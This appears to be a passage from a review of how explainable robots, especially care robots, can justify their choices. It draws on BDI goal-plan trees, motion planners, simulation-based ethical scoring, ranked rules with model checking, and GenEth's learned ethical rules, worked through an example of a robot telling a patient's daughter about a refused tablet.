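When the question does not name a foil, the method works out an answer for every valid foil and combines the answers, so it removes a factor only if that factor is irrelevant to every foil. A valid foil is another first step the agent could have taken at a choice in the tree, so telling a nurse is not a valid foil for Mrs Hall's robot. The method answers "I didn't" if somebody asks about an action that never happened.

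### The test on 1,000 random trees

To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at most five levels, two to five branches below each goal and at least 20 nodes (goals and actions). These settings were modelled on a published tree with 22 nodes, 14 of them actions. For every action in every tree, the program simulated a run in which the agent took that action. Where the type of choice allowed it, the program randomly decided which other options had been available. It then compared the number of factors in the full explanation with the number in the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

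Once the full explanations had more than 10 factors, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same, so they saved more as the full explanations grew. This makes sense because a full explanation includes factors from every level above the action, while a contrastive one starts where the action and the foil diverge. Winikoff also found large reductions on two trees from the Intention Progression Competition, one for a lift controller and one for logistics.

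The test counts factors, so it cannot show whether the remaining ones tell listeners what they wanted to know. Winikoff also ran an experiment with people, which had mixed results.

### Mrs Hall's two questions

At 19:00 Mrs Hall's robot has the goal of dealing with the evening tablet, which is a "one" choice between three actions.

| Option | Condition | At 19:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Remind her again | Fewer than three reminders so far | True: the robot has given two |
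| Accept the refusal | The tablet is not essential | False: the care plan marks it as essential |
| Tell the daughter | The daughter is reachable | True |

This version of the case adds a step before the scoring, in which the robot rules out accepting the refusal. It then compares the two remaining options. With the weights in the log, telling the daughter scores +1 and another reminder scores −1, so the robot prefers to tell her. To keep the example small, the actions have no preconditions. The next table applies Winikoff's definition one line at a time.

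| Line | What it collects | "Why did you tell my daughter?" | "Why not just remind me again?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals above the action, leaving out choices | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Preconditions of actions | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 | Conditions on the action and the goals above it | The daughter was reachable | The daughter was reachable |
| 4 | Failed conditions of other options in a "one" choice | The tablet is essential | The tablet is essential |
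| 5 and 6 | Failed conditions of earlier options in a "sone" choice | Nothing | Nothing |
| 7 | Available options that the robot preferred less | It preferred telling her to another reminder | It preferred telling her to another reminder |

The answers to both questions contain the same three factors. Either answer could be "I could reach your daughter, your care plan marks this tablet as essential, and I preferred telling her to reminding you again." Including the foil doesn't shorten the answer here because the tree has only one choice and no goals above it to filter out.

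This answer to "Why did you tell my daughter?" leaves out the two refusals and the purpose of the message. The developer can add both by extending the tree upwards. Suppose the tablet goal is the only branch of a larger goal, looking after Mrs Hall's health that evening, and the robot takes up the tablet goal only after two refusals. The larger goal does not involve a choice, so line 1 now includes it, and line 3 adds the refusals. The full explanation now has five factors, but the answer to "Why not just remind me again?" still has three, because the larger goal and the refusals apply equally to telling the daughter and reminding Mrs Hall.

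With this larger tree, the module also needs a rule for "why" questions that name no alternative. If it treats "Why did you tell my daughter?" as a comparison with an unstated alternative, it will again filter out the refusals and the health goal, because they apply to every alternative in the tree. The full explanation is better for Mrs Hall's first question.

The answer to her second question also contains something she didn't ask about. She wanted to know why the robot did not remind her again, but the fact that the tablet is essential explains why it did not accept her refusal. Line 4 collects every option that a failed condition ruled out at that choice, whether or not it is the foil. The coffee example does not show this because it has only two cards to choose from. A developer could limit lines 4 and 7 to the foil's branch, which would leave two factors: the daughter was reachable,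 and the robot preferred telling the daughter to giving another reminder. *Ex-Plan*, another method for contrastive explanations of BDI agents, also stresses the need to give the smallest sufficient set of information.

The remaining preference also needs checking, because the method infers it instead of reading it from the robot's records. The method assumes that the agent preferred the option it took to any other available option. This is true of Mrs Hall's robot, which compared scores. Gwendolen, however, normally takes the first applicable plan listed in the program. If a developer modelled that as a "one" choice, the module would report a preference when the robot had only followed the order of the list.

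A "sone" choice would represent such a robot correctly. If telling the daughter came first in the list, the three-option tree would answer both questions with "I could reach your daughter." This answer is faithful, but Mrs Hall would not learn that someone had put telling her daughter ahead of reminding her again. Winikoff notes that a developer can add each option's effects on the agent's values to the tree, which would let the module explain why the robot preferred one option. For Mrs Hall's robot, those values would be the ethical priorities behind the scores.

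### When the robot's belief is wrong

These methods start from what the agent believes, so they cannot determine whether the belief is correct. Under Koeman and colleagues' rules, the explanation of a sensor-based belief ends with the word "percept". If the Marquis robot mistakes Brenda for her husband, Brian, and gives the prompt to wash, the module can trace the prompt to the belief that Brian has entered the bathroom. If Brenda asks why the robot believed that, she will learn only that it perceived him there.

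Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, describe a design that could trace an explanation back to the robot's sensor data. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, while neural networks and other machine learning handle narrower tasks such as recognising objects. The agent and a component called the Explainer together form the "Central Executive". All information from the rest of the robot goes through this unit, or reaches it at the same time if other components exchange it directly. The Explainer can then store the raw sensor data together with the belief that the agent formed from it and the plan that the belief triggered.

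Their example is a wheeled rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. On its way to waypoint B, the rover detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, it can reply that its sensors detected an obstacle and that it must not hit obstacles. It can also show a picture of what it identified as an obstacle, so the operator can see whether the vision software made a mistake, though the picture won't explain why the mistake happened.

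A picture from the Marquis bathroom would show whether the robot saw Brenda or Brian, but a home robot should not keep pictures like that. The short audio clips in Mrs Hall's specification allow a similar check for speech.

The Explainer can also have the agent test an instruction without carrying it out, which Luckcuck and colleagues call a "dry-run". A nuclear inspector could ask, "Why can't you go to Waypoint X?" The agent would try to select the relevant plan, and the Explainer would report what prevented it, for example that the waypoint is too close to a storage drum. Similarly, Mrs Hall could ask, "Why can't you just take no for an answer?" and learn that the care plan marks her tablet as essential. Developers would probably have to modify the agent's reasoning loop to allow this.

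Luckcuck and colleagues proposed this design but had not yet built it. They expected that sending everything through one unit could create bottlenecks, so they let components communicate directly. No one has yet shown that a small home robot could process and store so much information without slowing down.

### When a motion planner chose the path

A BDI agent might decide that the robot should go to Mrs Hall's chair, but a separate program, the motion planner, usually chooses the route. If the robot goes through her bedroom and she asks why, the agent's trace will contain the decision to go to the chair but nothing about the route.

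A motion planner looks for a movement from a starting position to a target. The movement must satisfy constraints, such as avoiding collisions, and should keep a numerical cost low. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons why a planner might return path A when the user expected path B. Path A may have a lower cost, or path B may break a constraint. The planner may also have started its search from a guess that led it towards A, or run out of time before it found B. In the last two cases, B might have been the better path, so a module that always replied "my path was best" would sometimes be wrong.

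They built two prototype planners that can answer such questions and tested them on a simulated Toyota robot. In one test, the robot had to grasp a handle, and a hypothetical user asked why it had not approached from the front. The user's proposed path would have caused a small collision with an object behind the robot, so the planner found a similar path without the collision, asked whether the user meant that one, and explained that its original path had a lower cost.

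In another test, the planner had 10 seconds to find a way to a shelf. When the hypothetical user asked why the robot had not gone round the left side of the table, the program reran the search for about 30 seconds until it found a path similar to the one the user expected. The explanation was that the planner would have found the expected path if given 30 seconds. Answering the question took about three times as long as the original planning, a long wait for someone standing next to the robot.

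Brandão and colleagues showed four explanations of this kind to 29 roboticists with more than a year's experience of motion planning. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each type. The participants' median rating of how well their usual planners explained failures was a neutral 4. Three participants said that an explanation based on the time limit should also include why the other path took longer to find. These results are encouraging for developers but provide little evidence about older people at home. To ask about another path, the user had to specify it as a series of robot positions, which Brandão and colleagues consider unsuitable for non-experts. Mrs Hall would say "through the hall", and the module would need additional software to turn that into a path.

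Even then, the answer might not help her. In the handle test, the cost depended only on how fast the robot moved. If Mrs Hall's robot used a similar cost, "the route through your bedroom had a lower cost" would be true, but that cost would not account for her privacy. The developer could make the bedroom off limits or add a cost for entering it. The robot would then have a reason to go through the hall, and the module could give her that reason.

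### When the robot has no explicit goals

Some robots have no goal-plan tree. Sado and colleagues describe reactive agents, which respond directly to what they sense, one action at a time, without a model of the world. Many of these agents learn from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning. If Mrs Hall's robot worked like this, its log could contain sensor readings and actions, but the *why* function would have no plans or guards to connect them.

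One possible substitute is a policy graph, which models an agent's observed behaviour as situations linked by the actions that lead from one to another. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) uses such graphs to explain an action by the situation it helps to bring about. Winikoff suggests that his contrastive method might also work with policy graphs if researchers used them to attribute beliefs and intentions to the agent.

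However, those intentions would be an observer's interpretation and might have played no part in the robot's decision. If the robot usually messaged the daughter after two refusals, and she usually phoned her mother soon afterwards, the graph could support the answer "I wanted your daughter to phone you". That answer could be plausible but unfaithful, because the robot might have sent the message for another reason.

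## Explaining choices made under programmed ethical rules

A goal-plan tree lets the module report that Mrs Hall's robot preferred to tell her daughter rather than remind Mrs Hall again. To explain why, the module needs the ethical rules the robot used to compare the two options. Researchers in Bristol and Liverpool have put such rules into small robots that simulate the outcome of each possible action before choosing one. Their earlier robots merge the predicted outcomes into a single score. A later one keeps the outcomes separate and ranks them by rules that a person can read.

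### Scoring simulated outcomes

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, use the term "consequence engine" for the part of the robot that simulates possible actions. In their example, a person is walking towards a hole. The robot simulates four actions and scores the danger of each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
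|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the person, which here means bumping into her. An explanation module could build a good answer from this table: "I bumped into you because I predicted that you would fall into the hole if I did anything else."

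The team tested the idea with a virtual hole and two e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One e-puck acted as the robot and the other stood in for the person. Every half second, the robot simulated about 30 actions, each 10 seconds ahead. When it was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When the second e-puck headed for the hole, the robot left its route and deflected the other e-puck every time.

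The researchers then sent two stand-ins towards the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, the robot saved at least one about 58% of the time and both 9% of the time, so it saved neither in about 14 runs. Its scores favoured neither stand-in, and it could waste time trying to reach both. When it saved one, small differences in starting position and timing had usually made the engine detect that one's danger first. Winfield and colleagues could have added a tie-break rule but left it out because they thought it needed ethical grounds, not engineering ones.

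If a rescued person asked this robot "Why me?", the faithful answer would be "I noticed your danger first." An answer that cited priorities would be false, because the robot ranked neither person above the other. A module that always attributes a choice to a rule would get this case wrong.

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) moved the design to small humanoid NAO robots and gave it Asimov's three laws from science fiction. Under these laws, a robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and protect itself unless that breaks either of the first two.

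In four experiments, with a second robot again playing the human, the NAO turned away from a dangerous spot when nobody needed it there. It went to the dangerous spot when the human ordered it to. It blocked the human's path to danger, although this took the NAO closer to the danger than the human got. In the last experiment, it stopped the human first and then carried out the order it had been given.

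The software behind these choices turns the human's predicted distance from danger, *d* metres, into a safety value between 0 and 1:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

It scores the robot's safety in the same way. If the human's safety is above 0.75, which corresponds to about 36 cm from the dangerous spot, the action's final score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it obeys an order. At 0.75 or below, the final score is the human's safety. The robot switches to the best action only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, so that noise in the scores does not make the robot keep switching between actions. Vanderelst and Winfield say they chose the numbers in the safety formula arbitrarily and that other values gave similar results.

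"This action scored 0.7 and the other scored 0.1" would be a faithful explanation, but it would mean nothing to Mrs Hall. If the module had a log of the separate values and of which half of the scoring rule applied, it could instead tell her, "I ignored your order because I predicted that you would end up too close to danger."

Even then, the rule might not do what its designers intended. Suppose nobody has given an order, and one action would leave the human's safety at 0.9 and the robot's at 0.1, while another would leave the human's safety at 0.7. The second action scores 0.7, but the first scores at most 0.1 because only the robot's safety counts once the human's safety is above the cut-off. The robot would protect itself by choosing the action that is worse for the human, although Vanderelst and Winfield wanted its own safety to count only when the human would come to no harm. The four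 experiments did not expose this problem.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) warns that people can make mistakes both when they express their values as rules and when they program those rules.

### Ranking outcomes with readable rules

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, kept the simulation but replaced the single score with a BDI agent. The agent compares options on one measurement at a time, in this order:

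1. How far the human ends up from danger.
2. How close the robot gets to the place a human has ordered it to go.
3. How far the robot ends up from danger.
4. How far the robot has to walk, if the human is close to danger, or otherwise how long it can wait at the meeting point before the human arrives.

The agent moves to the next measurement only if two options tie. Each of the first three measurements has a threshold, and two options that both meet it also count as tied. For example, the agent treats two outcomes as equally safe for the human if both leave the human more than 1.5 metres from danger. If every option from the robot's ordinary controller would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could move into the human's path.

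In the rescue experiment, the human was walking towards a dangerous object, A, and the robot was on its way to a safe one, B. The robot compared five options: A, B and three points on the human's path. Going to A, B or the third point would have let the human get too close to danger. Going to either of the first two points would have kept the human far enough away, and the robot chose the first because that was safer for itself.

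The right explanation depends on the foil, the alternative the human asks about. If the human asks why the robot didn't go to B, the answer is "You would have walked too close to A." If the human asks why it didn't step in at the second point, the answer is "You would have been safe enough either way, and this was safer for me." To find each answer, the module goes down the list and stops at the first measurement that separates the two options. Anything lower on the list played no part in that comparison.

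The robot's ethical black box stores the agent's beliefs, the rule it applied and the result of each comparison, so the explanation module does not have to infer them. Bremner and colleagues reconstructed the decisions in five experiments from these logs, and the robot followed the intended order in all five. They describe one representative run of each experiment and did not test the explanations on listeners.

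### What formal verification adds

A log shows that the robot put the human's safety first on one occasion. The explanation "I always put your safety first" also requires evidence about decisions the robot has not yet made. Some of that evidence can come from a model checker, a program that runs through every combination of inputs the agent could receive and looks for one that breaks a stated requirement.

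Bremner and colleagues checked three requirements, one for each of Asimov's laws. The first was that the agent never chooses an option that leaves the human in significantly more danger than the alternative. With two options to compare, each check took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states of the program. With three options, there were so many combinations that the team gave up after a week. They then ran the checks on the assumption that the comparisons were consistent, so that if one option beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. Each check took 64 to 77 hours and covered about 1.7 million states, and the agent passed. In a supplement, they give informal proofs that the ranking is consistent in this way.

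The rescue experiment involved five options, so these checks do not cover every comparison the robot made in it. Bremner and colleagues consider three options enough because the planner adds three. The checker also works on a translation of the agent's program, which can introduce errors. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes an earlier attempt that rebuilt the 2014 consequence engine in a different language. Bremner and colleagues report that a model derived from that rebuilt version gave very different probabilities from the robot experiments. For their own robot, they wrote software that translates the agent's rules automatically.

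This type of verification covers the agent's choices but not the predictions it receives. The module can therefore claim at most, "I always choose the option that I predict is safest for you," and even that needs a qualification about the threshold.

### Mrs Hall's message under different rankings

Suppose Mrs Hall's robot ranks its duties in this way instead of weighting them, and each option keeps its earlier scores. No two options tie on preventing harm or on respecting autonomy, so whichever of these duties comes first determines which option the robot chooses.

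| Setting | Action | What decided it | Spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm first | Tell the daughter | On preventing harm, telling (+1) beats reminding (0) and accepting (−1) | "My settings put preventing harm first, and I expected telling your daughter to prevent the most harm." |
| Autonomy first | Accept the refusal | On autonomy, accepting (+2) beats reminding (−1) and telling (−2) | "My settings put your own decisions first, and you had said no twice." |
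| Preventing harm first, with 0 or more good enough | Remind her again | Telling and reminding tie on preventing harm; reminding (−1) beats telling (−2) on autonomy | "I expected either to be safe enough, and reminding you was less of an intrusion." |

The first two rows support the 2017 claim that fixed responses are easy to explain. The module looks up the ranking, finds the duty that determined the robot's choice, and fills in a sentence.

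In the third row, preventing harm still comes first, but the threshold makes telling the daughter and reminding Mrs Hall equally acceptable on that duty, so the robot then chooses between them based on autonomy. "I put preventing harm first" is true in both the first and third rows, although the robot acts differently in each, so the module has to mention the threshold whenever it affects the result. A strict ranking without thresholds also has a fault, because a one-point advantage in preventing harm outweighs any loss of autonomy.

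Thresholds are also hard to justify. In their last experiment, Bremner and colleagues lowered the danger threshold from 1.5 metres to 1 metre so that the rule about waiting time would work in their small arena. The robot then intervened much closer to the danger, because the later meeting point now counted as safe enough and gave it longer to wait. If somebody asked why 1 metre was safe enough, the answer would be that the room was small, which is a good reason in a laboratory but not in a care home. For Mrs Hall, moving the threshold from +1 to 0 changes whether her daughter gets a message, so the developer would need a reason for choosing one value over the other, beyond the software needing a number.

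### Scores that rest on a wrong prediction

Another reminder scores 0 on preventing harm because the robot expects it to make no difference. If Mrs Hall would give in at the third reminder, as some people do, the score should be higher, perhaps +2, and the robot should have reminded her. The robot would still have applied its ranking exactly as written, and a model checker would find no error.

The laboratory robots also made wrong predictions. Bremner and colleagues' simulator got the walking times wrong, so the robot reached the human from the side instead of meeting it on its path. This did little harm because the robot made a new plan about once a second. But Mrs Hall's robot cannot take back a message once her daughter has read it.

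An explanation can at least state the robot's prediction, so that Mrs Hall can correct it. For example, the robot could say "I expected another reminder to make no difference" instead of "I had to prevent harm". The module should also give the source of each score. According to Dennis and Fisher, simulation can predict physical safety but not risks to free will and autonomy, and is unlikely to be enough for judging privacy within a small group such as a family and its health workers. The −2 for telling the daughter would therefore have to come from another method or from a person. If the care manager entered it, the module should not present it as the robot's own calculation.

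Some predictions contain ethical assumptions. Bremner and colleagues' robot assumes that the human does not know which objects are dangerous, so stopping him looks like a rescue. Someone who knew about the danger and walked on anyway might call it interference. Mrs Hall, too, may know what the tablet does and have decided not to take it. Dennis and Fisher discuss a similar case in which a home-support robot makes sure that a smoker understands the risks and from then on leaves him alone. If Mrs Hall's robot had asked whether she knew what could happen without the tablet, it would have had better grounds for its next step, and the module could have given her a fuller explanation.

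### When "my rule says so" is true but not enough

Mrs Hall could accept that the robot's ranking caused the message and still ask why anyone should have adopted that ranking for her. The laboratory robots clearly show this gap between cause and justification. Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's laws because the laws are well known and simple, but acknowledged their obvious shortcomings. Their robot's explanations could trace every action to a law without giving a good reason for adopting that law.

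An explanation's wording can hide the gap between the ordinary meaning of an ethical term and what the robot implements. Charisi and colleagues point out that programmers can implement a general ethical term only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. For the NAO robots, "danger" means a distance in metres from an object. For Mrs Hall's robot, "harm" is a number in a table. If the module says "I did it to prevent harm", she will probably take the word in its much wider ordinary sense. Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* quotes a more modest description of such machines, that they attend to one kind of moral consideration. The module should claim only this, which is much weaker than claiming that the robot chose the right action all things considered.

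One way to narrow the gap is to test an action against several ethical theories. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes the HERA project, which does this using graphs of actions and their consequences. A module with these results could tell Mrs Hall that one theory supports the message and another opposes it. That would be more honest than citing a single rule, but somebody must still decide what the robot does when the theories conflict.

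Mrs Hall's log already names the person who approved each rule and threshold, and a developer can also record the reason for each one. If the care manager had added "two missed doses put her in hospital last year", the module could pass that on as the manager's reason. Mrs Hall might reply that her doctor has changed the dose since then, and she would know whom to tell. The record does not prove that the manager was right, but it gives her a reason she can dispute and someone to dispute it with. If the designer simply accepted a default, the robot has no such reason to give.

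Mrs Hall could also set the priorities herself. Charisi and colleagues suggest that users of care robots might configure the ethical settings or choose from a small number of presets. If she had chosen "preventing harm first" in March, the module could answer, "You asked me to put your safety first." This gives the cause and comes much closer to a justification, because she chose the rule herself. It is still open to challenge, since respecting her autonomy could mean following either her choice in March or her refusal of the tablet tonight. Charisi and colleagues add that many users may keep the default, which would make "you asked me to" misleading. People with dementia, like Brian Marquis, may be unable to choose a ranking or remember choosing one, and then someone else has to take responsibility for it.

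### "What would you do if I fell?"

Few people can choose sensibly between "preventing harm first" and "autonomy first" in the abstract. Charisi and colleagues propose that the robot help people choose by explaining what would happen in different situations. A robot that already simulates its actions has most of the software needed. The simulation normally starts from sensor data, but to answer "What would you do if I fell?", the module starts it from an imagined state in which Mrs Hall is on the floor. It then simulates the available options, applies the usual ranking and reports the highest-ranked option instead of carrying it out.

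The user's question leaves out details that matter, such as whether she can speak, so the module has to ask about them or give a conditional answer: "If you didn't answer me, I would call your daughter. If you told me not to call anyone, it would depend on your settings."

For the second possibility, suppose that calling for help scores +2 on preventing harm and −2 on autonomy, while doing as she says scores −2 and +2. The robot calls for help if preventing harm ranks first, but leaves her on the floor if autonomy does. Mrs Hall might have chosen "autonomy first" because of the tablets, without thinking about falls at all, and the simulated answer would show her the consequence before she had a real fall.

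Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle. Winfield and colleagues' simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so simulating the hour after a fall would take six seconds for each option. The harder task is building a simulator that can predict what happens in that hour. The simulators in these experiments predict where two robots will move in an almost empty arena. They do not model injuries, telephone calls or whether a daughter answers.

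Because programmed rules do not change with experience, an answer given today about a fall will still be correct next month if nobody changes the settings and the robot interprets the fall as it was interpreted in the simulation. Ties are an exception, since which of two people the 2014 robot saved would have depended on which one it noticed first.

The fall also shows that a single ranking may be too crude for a whole household. The priorities could depend on the situation, as they do in Ethan, a system that Dennis and Fisher describe and that was tried out on scenarios with unmanned aircraft. Charisi and colleagues suggest that a policy written in advance should govern decisions that could involve someone's death, while the owner's preferences should govern those that affect autonomy. Mrs Hall could then put her own decisions first for tablets and still have the robot call for help after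 a serious fall. The module would have to explain which policy applied and why the robot treated the situation as life-threatening, a judgement that could be as open to dispute as the ranking.

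## Explaining ethical rules learned from cases

Someone wrote the ranking in Mrs Hall's settings by hand, but a robot can also learn an ethical rule from people's judgements about particular cases and still state the rule afterwards. One method, inductive logic programming, is a form of machine learning that takes examples labelled true or false and searches for general rules that cover every true example and no false ones. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, recommend it for ethics because it can learn from a small number of examples and because people can read and adjust the rules it produces. An explanation module can then quote the learned rule directly, without a second, simpler model to approximate it.

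### How GenEth learns a rule

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a program that learns ethical rules through a dialogue with ethicists. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe the steps:

1. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, says which is better, and lists the features that matter, such as harm or respect for autonomy.
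2. GenEth turns each feature into a duty to minimise or maximise it. Each action becomes a list of whole-number scores, one per duty, like a row in Mrs Hall's table.
3. GenEth subtracts the worse action's numbers from the better action's. The result is a positive case. Subtracting the other way round gives a negative case.
4. GenEth looks for a rule that covers every positive case and no negative one.

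The rule consists of one or more clauses, and each clause sets a lower bound on the difference for each duty. If Δd₁ is the difference between two actions on the first duty, and so on up to Δdₙ, the first action is preferable when

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) or … or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ and … and Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

Here each v is a bound and m is the number of clauses. The program starts with every bound at its lowest possible value, so the rule covers every case, and raises the bounds until the rule covers no negative cases. If that also excludes a positive case, the program adds another clause for it and repeats the process.

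Anderson and Anderson's main example is a car that must decide whether to take over from its driver. After six cases, GenEth had produced a rule with five clauses. An ethicist can read all five, but a rule with almost one clause per case has not generalised very far.

### A rule for refused tablets

Suppose a panel of ethicists has judged three fictional cases for Mrs Hall's robot. Each case has three numbers, which compare telling a relative with the alternative on preventing harm, respecting autonomy and doing good, in that order. Each number is the difference between two scores on the same scale as before, so it can range from −4 to +4.

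| Case | Differences | Panel's choice | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mr Reed refuses a heart tablet. Tell his son or accept? | +2, −4, +3 | Tell | Harm ≥ −1 |
| 2. Mrs Shah refuses a vitamin tablet. Tell her daughter or accept? | 0, −4, +1 | Accept | Harm ≥ 1, or harm ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −3 |
| 3. Mr Cole refuses a blood-thinning tablet. Tell his wife or remind him again? | +1, −1, +1 | Tell | Harm ≥ 1, or harm ≥ 0 and autonomy ≥ −3 |

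For Mrs Hall, telling her daughter rather than accepting the refusal changes the duties by +2, −4 and +2. The rule from Mr Reed's case covers this, because the +2 for preventing harm is above the bound of −1. It does not cover the reverse, which scores −2 on harm, so the robot prefers telling. But the rule is much too broad, because it would let the robot report anything to a relative, however private, if doing so was no more than one point worse at preventing harm.

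The rule from Mr Reed's case has to change to fit Mrs Shah's, in which she refuses a vitamin tablet. Telling her daughter and accepting the refusal are equal on harm, so the rule allows both, but the panel allowed only accepting. Raising the bound on harm to 1 would rule out both actions, so GenEth's method adds a clause that takes autonomy into account.

The rule still doesn't rank telling Mrs Hall's daughter above or below reminding Mrs Hall again, because each option meets a different clause. Adding Mr Cole's case raises the harm bound in the autonomy clause from −1 to 0, and the robot then prefers telling to reminding and reminding to accepting. The rule now works much like the hand-written ranking that puts preventing harm first, although the robot learned it from three cases and nobody on the panel had to believe in such a ranking.

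### Citing the rule and a precedent

Anderson and Anderson point out that a system can find the clauses that led to its choice, trace them to the cases they came from, and cite those cases in support. Mrs Hall's robot could answer:

"I told your daughter because I expected that to prevent more harm than accepting your refusal. My rule puts preventing harm first. I learned it from cases that a panel of ethicists judged. In the closest case, a man refused a heart tablet, and the panel chose to tell his son."

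The module can find the closest case by adding up the differences between each case's numbers and Mrs Hall's, ignoring signs. Mr Reed's case is 1 point from Mrs Hall's, Mrs Shah's is 3 and Mr Cole's is 5. Citing a precedent gives Mrs Hall a specific comparison to dispute, since she can reply that her tablet is nothing like a heart tablet. If the training cases involve real patients, the module must leave out anything that would identify them.

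However, the closest case may not have influenced the rule. The developer can check by removing it and running the learning again. Without Mr Reed's case, a single clause (harm ≥ 0 and autonomy ≥ −3) fits the other two cases, and under that clause neither telling Mrs Hall's daughter nor accepting the refusal is preferred to the other. His case therefore affected the rule, and citing it is faithful. Mrs Shah's case mattered too, although the panel decided it the other way, because it set the harm bound at 1. The module could use it to show Mrs Hall the rule's limit: "If it had been a vitamin tablet, I would have preferred accepting your answer to telling her."

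A rule can also fit every case for a poor reason. If the developer replaces "harm ≥ 1" with "doing good ≥ 2", the rule still agrees with the panel on all three cases, and the robot still tells Mrs Hall's daughter. The module would then say that the robot expected telling her to do more good, which would accurately describe the new rule. The cases do not show which reason the panel had. Preventing harm and doing good have identical scores for all three of Mrs Hall's options, so more cases like hers would not help. The developer needs a case where the two scores differ, such as one where a tablet makes someone more comfortable but prevents no harm.

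### When two identical cases have different answers

Suppose the panel later considers a woman whose differences are the same as Mrs Hall's, but who has discussed the risks with her doctor and decided against the tablet. This time the panel accepts the refusal. GenEth treats two cases with the same numbers and opposite verdicts as a contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist must add a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a wider range of scores for an existing one. Here the new feature could be whether the person made an informed decision.

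Learning ethical rules from cases has an advantage over using a fixed list of duties, because the designers don't have to anticipate everything. But somebody has to supply the case that exposes a gap in the rules, so the people who choose the cases have much the same influence as the people who choose the duties.

### The Andersons' eldercare robots

The Andersons had used inductive logic programming in health care before GenEth. Their MedEthEx program dealt with a medical dilemma involving three duties and 18 possible combinations of values. According to Anderson, Anderson and Armen, it needed only four training cases to produce a rule that covered the rest. A later system, EthEl, applied the approach to reminding a patient to take medication.

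The closest published match to Mrs Hall's case is a rule for deciding whether to notify an overseer, such as a nurse, when someone refuses medicine. In an example from Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, notifying scores +1 on minimising harm and −1 on respecting autonomy, while not notifying scores the opposite. The difference is +2 and −2. GenEth's rule prefers notifying if any of these conditions is true:

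- It is at least 1 point better on minimising harm.
- It is at least 3 points better on benefit.
- It is no more than 1 point worse on harm, 3 points worse on benefit and 1 point worse on autonomy.

The refused medicine meets the harm condition, so the robot notifies. Mrs Hall's developer could not copy this rule unchanged, because its autonomy scores run only from −1 to +1. The largest loss of autonomy it allows is therefore 2 points, but Mrs Hall loses 4 on her robot's scale. The Andersons ran a prototype on a NAO robot and believed it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

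*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) extended the approach to a simulated and a physical robot. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) lists the robot's ten yes-or-no perceptions (such as "refused medication"), six actions and seven duties. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests, turns the perceptions into a score for each action on each duty, 42 scores in all. The learned rule then sorts the actions from most to least preferable. The decision tree is also learned, from examples supplied by the project's ethicist. If someone asks why notifying scores −2 on autonomy, the module has to go back to those examples, because the rule for sorting actions does not contain the answer.

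One of the six actions is to warn the patient that the robot will notify an overseer if she continues to refuse or does not respond. In a table of scores from Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, warning subtracts 1 point for autonomy and notifying subtracts 2. Mrs Hall's robot had no option to warn her. A warning at 19:00 would have given her the explanation while she could still change her mind or object.

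Sources disagree about whether this work produced a robot that can explain itself. Dennis and Fisher report that GenEth can show how two options compared on each feature and which rule decided between them. Liao and colleagues write that the robot, at the time, could not explain why it took an action because much of its knowledge was informal and implicit. Both can be true, since a program may store readable clauses but lack the software to connect them to what the robot perceived and how it scored its options on a particular occasion.

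Liao and colleagues propose filling that gap with formal argumentation. Each possible action gets an argument that rests on an assumption about its ethical effects, and arguments can attack one another's assumptions. The surviving arguments correspond to the robot's choice, and the defeated ones help explain why it rejected the alternatives. Liao and colleagues favour this kind of justification partly because earlier research found it the most effective type of explanation for changing users' attitudes to a system. That is a doubtful reason for using it in Mrs Hall's home, where the module is meant to inform her, not persuade her.

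### Comparing GenEth with ethicists

To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, treatment decisions, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances, or about 88%. Most of the ethicists agreed with GenEth on every question, and all five did on 17.

These figures overstate the program's performance. About 60% of the questions were cases it had trained on, and its method guarantees that its answers to those match the trainers' judgments. One of the five judges was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it on 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. The test compared only choices, not reasons, so it could not distinguish a rule about preventing harm from one about doing good if both led to the same action.

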